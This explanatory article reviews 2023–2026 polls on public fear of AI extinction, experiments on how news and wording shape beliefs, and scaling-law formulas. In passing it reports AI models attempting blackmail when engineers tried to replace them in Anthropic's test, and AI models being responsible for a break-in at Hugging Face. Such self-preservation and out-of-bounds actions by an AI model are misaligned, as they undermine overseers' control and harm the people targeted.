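| Politico/Public First | Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 online | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 | AI acting alone, and people using AI, to do harm | Most feared AI acting alone; more feared people using it |
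| Reuters/Ipsos | Reuters | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 online | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Future AI as a potential threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Associated Press and NORC, a research organization | Published in October | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
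| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | ABC News and the Washington Post | October | Risk of human extinction from AI | 33% "high risk" |

The news organizations and university that sponsored these six polls don't campaign for AI regulation, though striking numbers help them attract readers. The Future of Life Institute does campaign for it, and its 2025 survey found that 64% of adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. That result seems to suit the institute's position, but its sponsorship probably doesn't explain the broad support for caution, since 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development.

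### Comparing 46% in 2023 with 73% in 2026

YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% are not directly comparable, because the two questions describe different events. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival. Anyone who worries about the end of the human race should also worry about a threat to it, but a person can worry about a threat and still expect humanity to survive. Quinnipiac's wording should therefore produce a higher figure even if both pollsters asked on the same day, so the 27-point difference does not measure how much fear of extinction rose in the three and a half years between the polls.

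Comparing British and American polls suggests how much a question's wording may affect the answers. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned about the possibility that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Six months earlier, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Britons may worry more than Americans, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference. When Public First asked the same question in six countries in September 2026, including Britain and the United States, the results were within ten points of one another.

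People without an opinion also affect the comparison, since they made up about 13% of YouGov's sample in April 2023 but only about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among people who gave an opinion, the concerned share was about 53% in the YouGov poll (46 ÷ 86) and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll (73 ÷ 98). Excluding people without an opinion therefore narrows the gap from 27 points to 21, so about 6 points of the original gap don't reflect a change in views about AI.

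YouGov draws its samples from an online panel that people choose to join, while Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone for its AI poll in March 2026. Some people answer differently when speaking to an interviewer than when answering on a screen.

Earlier questions in the same survey could have influenced the answers too. YouGov's first poll mentioned the pause letter and its "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. After critics raised this, YouGov ran the second poll with the pause question at the end. This poll also listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and first asked people whether AI could possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%, so these changes made little difference.

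However, the second poll showed that concern is not a consistent estimate of risk. YouGov first asked about human extinction in general, without naming a cause, and 43% were concerned. It then asked about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and 66% were concerned. Extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction, so the general figure should have been at least as high. Merely naming a vivid cause seems to increase concern.

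The best evidence that fear rose by less than 27 points is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which in September 2026 compared new answers to a question with those from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. For concern among the whole public to have risen by 27 points, it would have had to rise much more among moderates than the 19 points it rose among liberals.

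Wording doesn't always matter this much. YouGov randomly split respondents in its second 2023 poll into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% with only the letter's argument, and 60% with arguments from both sides. Each group had only about 330 people, so a difference of less than about 7 points could be chance. The results therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

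Describing AI in an alarming way may affect how people answer polls. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities polled Americans without that description, and 48% expected more good than harm. Its poll also offered more finely graded answers, so the description may explain only part of the difference.

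### Whether opinion follows releases and incidents

Polls can show whether fear has changed only if they repeat a question in the same words. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that such long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare.

YouGov (2025) and Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* provide earlier readings for two of the series below. The non-partisan Pew Research Center has the longest useful series, which began in 2021.

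| Repeated question | Share giving the worried answer |
|---|---|
| Pew, US: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 |
| YouGov, US: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 |
| YouGov, US: AI will have a negative effect on society | 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April, 47% in June |
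| Quinnipiac, US: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Annenberg, US: AI will have a negative impact on the country over ten years | 42% in February–March 2026, 39% in June–July 2026 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September 2026 |

Some of these changes are too small to interpret. A margin of error of 3 points means a poll's result would usually fall within 3 points of the figure for the whole population, if sampling were the only source of error. Two polls can err in opposite directions, so the margin for the change between them is larger, about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)). The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series could therefore be chance, although The Straits Times describes the new figure as the highest since the series began in March.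 YouGov's rise from 37% to 43% is barely larger than the margin for that change, which is about 5.7 points.

The clearest jump in concern about AI came in 2023. Pew's December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT launched, and the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited had hardly changed since the previous year. By August 2023, that share had risen by 14 points. Sydney, GPT-4 and the warnings of spring 2023 came between the two surveys.

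Britain had a similar jump. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction (YouGov, 2023). In the first year, 5% chose robots or AI, and in 2023 YouGov reported a sudden ten-point increase. Both results fit Ryazanov and colleagues' finding that alarm in the news grew over the months after ChatGPT's launch.

Public worry has not simply followed capability. Pew's figure stayed level for two years after 2023 while developers released much better models. Concern about extinction had fallen when YouGov repeated its question in November 2023, and by March 2025 it was 9 points below its April 2023 level. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar figure, 36%, from a survey of 1,110 Americans in late 2024.

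YouGov first asked the question soon after the pause letter, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. Pollsters tend to ask about a danger when people are already talking about it, so a first reading may be a temporary peak, and some of the later fall could be a return to normal.

Concern about extinction rose again between March and June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out. Anthropic published its blackmail test in May, which might have contributed. But the share of respondents who expected AI to harm society had been growing since December, so the test can't explain the whole rise in pessimism.

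The events of 2026 are a better test because they were more serious. Claude Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face attack and Astra all came between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53% between those polls, a change well within the margin of error. The 11-point rise happened before March.

The attack may have worried people in ways that Quinnipiac's question didn't capture. The question was about people's day-to-day lives, which the break-in hardly touched. A person could read about it, become more afraid of losing control of AI, and still expect AI to help them write emails. Also, someone who already expected more harm than good could not give a more worried answer.

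The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a stricter comparison because 1,241 people answered both of its surveys. Negativity about AI's future impact on the country fell by 2.4 points, with an uncertainty range from a 7.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise, so a large increase in pessimism is very unlikely. Over the same four months, however, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

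The second Annenberg survey began after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its results count against the idea that the announcement caused a lasting rise in general pessimism. The survey provides almost no evidence of how the Hugging Face attack affected public opinion, because interviewing ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and two days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

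#### Politics and the problem of cause

The split between liberals and conservatives is another reason to doubt that events alone drive fear. Both groups lived through the same releases and incidents, but only liberals became much more worried about extinction. Some people may have followed their political leaders, since President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and favoured rapid development. The two groups may also have read different accounts of what happened.

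The partisan split seems to be recent. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools for better reasoning, found no statistically significant link between politics and overall concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that by late September, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But the size of the divide depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News reported that views did not closely follow party lines.

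Timing alone can't show what caused a change in opinion, especially in September 2026, when many events happened within a few weeks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so the companies' warnings may have worried people as much as anything the models did. To separate these causes, a pollster would have to question people just before and after each event, or compare people who had heard of it with similar people who had not.

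### Extinction compared with other worries

When people rate several dangers on the same scale, extinction usually comes near the bottom. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 16% of Americans were very concerned that AI would end the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading video and audio, 50% about growing dependence on technology and 46% about a decline in face-to-face contact. In the same month, Pew found that half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to make them better.

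The order was similar in October 2026, after the summer's incidents. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked which dangers carried a high risk:

| Danger | Americans who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

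This doesn't mean that people consider extinction less important than unemployment. A less likely danger can deserve more attention if it is much worse, and these questions don't ask people to weigh the two dangers against each other. If a third of a city's adults told a pollster that it faced a high risk of flooding, officials would be concerned even if more people were worried about rents.

Extinction also ranks low among concerns when the question covers all technology instead of only AI. In another American survey, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy.

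Americans are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in general than to worry about their own. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier. In an Annenberg poll at about the same time, only 29% were worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. In YouGov's surveys of workers, the share with that worry stayed at 34% or 35% from July 2023 to June 2025. The ABC poll found a similar but smaller gap, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 49% calling it bad for them personally.

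People who fear extinction from AI do not always have a low opinion of it. In 2023, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Using a chatbot may show people both how helpful it is and how capable it has become. Age may also explain the 2023 result, since adults under 30 were twice as concerned about extinction from AI as those over 65.

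Travis M., writing for Clearer Thinking, compared 16 worries about AI in October 2025. People worried least that AI systems might suffer. Demographics such as sex, together with spirituality, explained only 8% of the variation in how worried people were overall.

### Outside the United States

For Politico, Public First put its question to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Irtafax's Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("People want to slow AI's development", 2026) reports that between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought it almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51%. Respondents gave similar answers in countries with different governments and news media, so American politics alone does not explain the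 fear.

Adults in Britain most often name everyday problems as the important issues facing the UK. In a June 2026 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 88% named the cost of living, 78% the NHS and 70% the economy (ONS, 2026). When asked how AI might harm them, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news is fake and 77% the use of their personal data without consent.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that the public worried most about privacy and trust, while half used AI every week.

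From 3 to 6 November 2026, the science website Naked Science and the polling group Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in Russia a more direct question about whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) says that more than 60% called them justified, though its figures of 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather" add up to 59%. Another 31% called them exaggerated.

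In Russia, 68% of people over 60 said fears of losing control of AI were justified, compared with 49% of adults under 30. The age pattern was reversed in YouGov's American poll of April 2023, in which 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Losing control of AI is a milder outcome than extinction, and the polls were taken three and a half years apart, but the Russian results show that young people are not always the most worried about AI.

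## Experiments on how reading changes beliefs

Polls about AI and analyses of news coverage can't establish that the coverage caused people's worry. People who are already uneasy about AI may read more about its dangers, and a real event can produce both headlines and fear. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave Swiss survey, found that acceptance of AI fell between the waves and that people wanted more human control. The researchers think that news stories about the failures of language models "likely" contributed, and that differences in coverage partly explain why opinion shifted differently in Switzerland's language regions. They may be right, but the survey can't test this because nobody controlled what the respondents read.

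In an experiment, researchers decide at random who reads which text. The groups should then be alike in politics, temperament and everything else, apart from differences due to chance. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference. But the reading is artificial, because participants are paid to read and usually answer questions a few minutes later.

### Human words for machines

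Critics of AI journalism often object to saying that a program "thinks" or "decides" because, they say, such language makes readers overestimate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited American adults with no background in computer science and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test.

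Four groups read seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles. Two groups read about language models and two about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. For each subject, the researchers wrote a humanizing version and a plainer one with the same substance. One article's humanizing version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which the plainer version replaced with "the mechanisms behind them".

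Participants answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Hou and colleagues then compared how much each group had changed:

effect of humanizing words = change in the humanizing group − change in the plain group

Subtracting each group's starting rating matters because the groups did not start out equal. After reading about language models, the humanizing group rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points higher than the plain group on a five-point scale, but the gap was the same size before they read anything. Both groups became more positive by 0.13 points, so the wording made no visible difference. The initial gap could be due to chance, or to the researchers assigning people to groups before dropping those who failed the reading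 test.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to weigh the evidence. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. A value of 10 favours an effect as strongly as a value of one tenth favours no effect. Hou and colleagues treated values between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

With the two subjects combined, the evidence favoured no effect of humanizing language on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six.

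One of those six was loss of human control, the outcome closest to the fear of superintelligence. Agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points in the humanizing group and 0.41 in the plain group, so the humanizing words might have made the drop about 0.12 points smaller. But for the articles on recommendation systems, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so both differences could plausibly be due to chance.

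These results are much stronger evidence against a large effect of humanizing words than against a small one. Calculating a Bayes factor requires an assumption about how big an effect would be if it existed, and the researchers assumed a typical size of one eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they repeated the analysis with half that size, only two of the 13 outcomes for language models showed evidence for no effect, and the rest were inconclusive.

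It does give a reason to doubt that removing words like "thinks" from a few articles would noticeably calm readers. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which humanizing or trust-related wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products. These results don't refute the criticism of such wording, because a phrase can be misleading even if it doesn't change a reader's overall opinion of AI.

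### Articles about catastrophe

A fifth group of 97 people read openly alarming material: a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and Anthropic's account of the experiments in which models attempted blackmail. Hou and colleagues included this group to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all.

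After reading, readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on average (Bayes factor 147,324), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 36.87). The Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. A fall of 0.40 points is equivalent to 40 in every 100 readers moving one step down the scale and the rest not moving.

The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, which is surprising because the articles were about that danger. The study's design is probably the reason. The researchers measured the effect of the alarming articles by comparing readers' answers before and after reading, without a control group chosen for the purpose, and they changed the statements about losing control of AI between the two surveys. Participants first rated fairly mild claims, such as that people may rely too much on AI for important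 decisions, and later rated stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement could fall simply because the later statements were harder to accept.

The four groups that read neutral articles answered the same questions, so they can serve as a rough comparison.

| Average change after reading, in points on a five-point scale | Catastrophe articles | Language models (humanizing / plain) | Recommendation systems (humanizing / plain) |
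|---|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.13 / +0.13 | +0.10 / +0.05 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 / +0.27 | +0.16 / +0.13 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.29 / −0.41 | −0.75 / −0.69 |

This comparison strengthens the findings on society and safety testing, because every other group moved the opposite way. It also suggests that the catastrophe articles did raise fear of losing control. Agreement on that topic fell in all five groups, but it fell least among readers of those articles. The apparent effect is about 0.2 points compared with the articles on language models and almost 0.6 compared with those on recommendation systems. The two figures may differ because one of the language-model articles was about how little anyone understands these systems, and one of the later statements was about AI acting in ways that nobody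 fully understands. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The alarming articles gave readers a darker view of AI's effect on society, but did not seem to change whether they expected AI to match or replace doctors, teachers and other people. On a combined measure of those expectations, the data were about seven times as probable if the articles had no effect as if they had one. This is some evidence that people can become more alarmed about AI without thinking it more capable.

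Readers of the catastrophe articles also used more humanizing language to describe a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 is within the range they define as inconclusive.

The researchers conclude that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. Their results fit that conclusion, but the catastrophe articles differed from the others in both substance and style. One compares AI with nuclear weapons and warns that the clock is ticking. The researchers left this language unchanged, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from the facts and how much from the dramatic writing.

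#### Positive and negative news stories

*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports a larger experiment on the slant of news stories, though about factory robots instead of language models. The researchers randomly gave 1,150 people in Germany one of six short mock newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people. Each article described either a gain or a loss in safety, job security or workers' autonomy. The slant changed how people rated the robots' risks, benefits and overall value.

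The article's tone also changed how people weighed the robots' risks and benefits. Perceived risk counted more heavily against the robots' overall value after a negative article (a coefficient of −0.69) than after a positive one (−0.52). The riskier people thought the robots were, the less the robots' benefits added to that value. If the same is true of language models, a frightened reader might give less credit to good news about them, but findings about factory robots may not carry over.

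Brauner and colleagues call this framing, but their articles differed in content as well as wording, so the experiment is not a pure test of framing in Entman's sense. One positive article reported that assembly robots reduce the risk of accidents, while its negative counterpart described a loss of safety. People who receive different information ought to reach different conclusions. Hou and colleagues' humanizing and plain versions came closer to presenting the same facts in different words, and the effect nearly disappeared in that comparison.

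Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen reported in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI, and Hou and colleagues chose openly alarming articles partly because of that work. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 survey experiment by Bingaman and others as evidence that media framing influences attitudes toward AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of research on public attitudes by Biały, Elliot and Meckin, also covers that experiment. The review describes a 2022 study by Brewer and others as a follow-up survey, so that study can't separate cause from correlation as an experiment can.

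Support for a policy is also different from a belief about danger. A reader could turn against AI development because of an article about jobs and still think superintelligence is impossible.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. This is a claim about cause and effect, so an experiment can test at least part of it.

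*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the New York Times.

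Participants then rated outcomes on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" was how probable the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood and impact separately after realizing that their capability question might mix the two.

If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who saw the headlines should rate these harms lower. The table gives the headlines' effects. The adjusted p-value accounts for the 69 hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four of 69 tests would be expected to give an unadjusted p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A low adjusted p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

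| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
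| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one of the seven results for immediate harms suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms. In the second experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The same headlines seemed, if anything, to make immediate harms look more likely. The lower impact rating deserves some weight, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

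People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw, which agrees with the polls.

Hoes and Gilardi give good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers dismiss present harms. But they measured this with ratings, and a participant can give every danger a 10. The claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms is often about front-page space and legislators' time, which are limited. Warnings could affect how these are used even if no reader's opinion changed. The researchers also asked participants for rankings, which do force a choice, but their published test of the claim uses the ratings.

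#### Attention, money and laws

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked for signs of competition over those resources after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023. Grunewald works on AI governance and acknowledges being closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

The US executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Organizations that focus on present harms were still receiving money. In August, for example, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Well-known critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

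The results from internet searches were more mixed. Using a simple statistical model, Grunewald estimated that greater interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. For most other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Three of the four discussions about risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 covered subjects related to existential risk, which was one piece of evidence for distraction. Grunewald thought this focus was natural for an international meeting, which has most reason to discuss global dangers.

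Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT, so money and attention for present harms could have grown even if warnings about extinction slowed that growth. Measuring such an effect would require knowing what would have happened without the warnings. Grunewald accepts that each piece of evidence is weak, and most of it covers only a few months. The evidence makes a sudden collapse in concern for present harms very unlikely, but a slower or smaller loss remains possible.

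### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A longer argument might persuade people more than a headline, which takes seconds to read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured opinion before and after an event of about an hour. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

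Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

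| How much people had already heard about the arguments | Respondents | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other respondent had heard nothing about the subject. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, so the apparent reversal among experts means little. The larger change among newcomers is more convincing and makes sense, since people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew before.

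People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among newcomers, at 0.80 points. An hour-long event can make people feel they understand a subject without making their estimates more accurate.

This audience was unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll. Kestin and Soares had no control group either, so some of the change could have come from people answering the question a second time or wanting to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares also co-authored the study of his own talk. A talk to randomly chosen people might change opinions more, because fewer of them would know the arguments, or less, because fewer would be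 inclined to accept them.

### What researchers have yet to test

Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% were surveys, and only 12.4% (about 31 studies) were survey experiments. Studies of AGI were "almost absent". Researchers therefore know much more about how people feel about AI in medicine or at work than about what makes them believe superintelligence is coming.

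One gap in this research is the effect of repeated exposure. The effect of a single article may fade by the next morning, while an effect too small to detect could grow if people see the same message every day. If each article raised worry by 0.03 points, ten would raise it by 0.3. But readers might get used to the message, and then the tenth article would have almost no effect. Researchers could vary the number of articles people read over several weeks while keeping the content similar. That would also test Kasperson and colleagues' idea that the volume of information can amplify a risk by itself.

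Hou and colleagues, Hoes and Gilardi, Brauner and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all collected their final answers soon after people had read or listened, so their results don't show whether the effects last. Questioning the same participants again a month later would show whether the experience had changed their beliefs or only their mood.

The questions used so far are less suited to measuring beliefs about timing. The Harvard survey gave no time frame. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the next ten years, but a reader who came to expect superintelligence in 20 years instead of 60 could give the same answer before and after reading. Asking people for the year by which they think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving would detect that change, and a separate question about anxiety would show whether anxiety changes with the expected date.

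These experiments also didn't test whether people react differently to a headline when they read the details of the finding behind it. A future experiment could use Anthropic's blackmail test. One group could read only the headline that a model had turned to blackmail when engineers tried to replace it, a second could read the headline and the conditions of the test, and a third could read only the conditions. If the details reduced worry, the headline alone would have been making people more afraid than the finding justified. But the details might increase worry, because readers would also learn how often the model attempted blackmail.

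## What scaling laws do and do not predict

People often believe superintelligence is coming because language models improved as companies made them bigger, so they expect even bigger models to be better still. That expectation has more evidence behind it than most predictions about technology. Researchers can use small, cheap training runs to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text. They are far worse at estimating what the larger model will be able to do, which is what people fear.

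### The formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying the size of the model by some factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they estimated:

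loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's starting size. Similar laws held for data and for training compute, where a tenfold increase lowered the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network mattered very little. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending at the largest sizes they tested, but they noted that the curves must flatten eventually because the loss can't reach zero.

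Kaplan and colleagues' results suggested that a company with ten times more compute should make its model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this approach for the next two years and trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then showed that this was a poor use of compute. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed the disagreement partly to a technical choice in the earlier work that had made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's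 earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on far less data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula, in which D is the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on finite data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so multiplying both N and D by ten takes a hundred times the compute.

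| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Loss above the 1.69 floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the loss that scaling can still remove. The gain per token looks small, since a loss of 1.94 is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 14%, and a loss of 1.81 is equivalent to 16%. But small gains compound over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.12 per token, the model gives a real 100-token passage a probability about 160,000 times higher (e¹²). Neither comparison shows whether the model can now write a correct proof.

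The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of DeepMind's runs from the position and colour of dots in a published graph, then fitted the formula again:

loss = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

With these constants, the first two cases in the table come to about 1.97 and 1.89 instead of 1.94 and 1.81. Besiroglu and colleagues found, and DeepMind's researchers confirmed, that the original calculation had stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding added to the error, since shortening one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

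The new constants still support the practical advice. They imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70. But the higher floor changes long-range forecasts substantially. It puts a model like Chinchilla 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25, which cuts the estimated improvement left from scaling by more than a third.

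### How far ahead the loss is predictable

Predictions get less reliable the further they extend beyond the models researchers have trained. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the exponent matters more with every tenfold increase in scale, and an error in the floor adds to it. A change in the training method or the data can also shift the whole curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a fitted power law summarizes a pattern over some range without identifying its cause, so it doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue.

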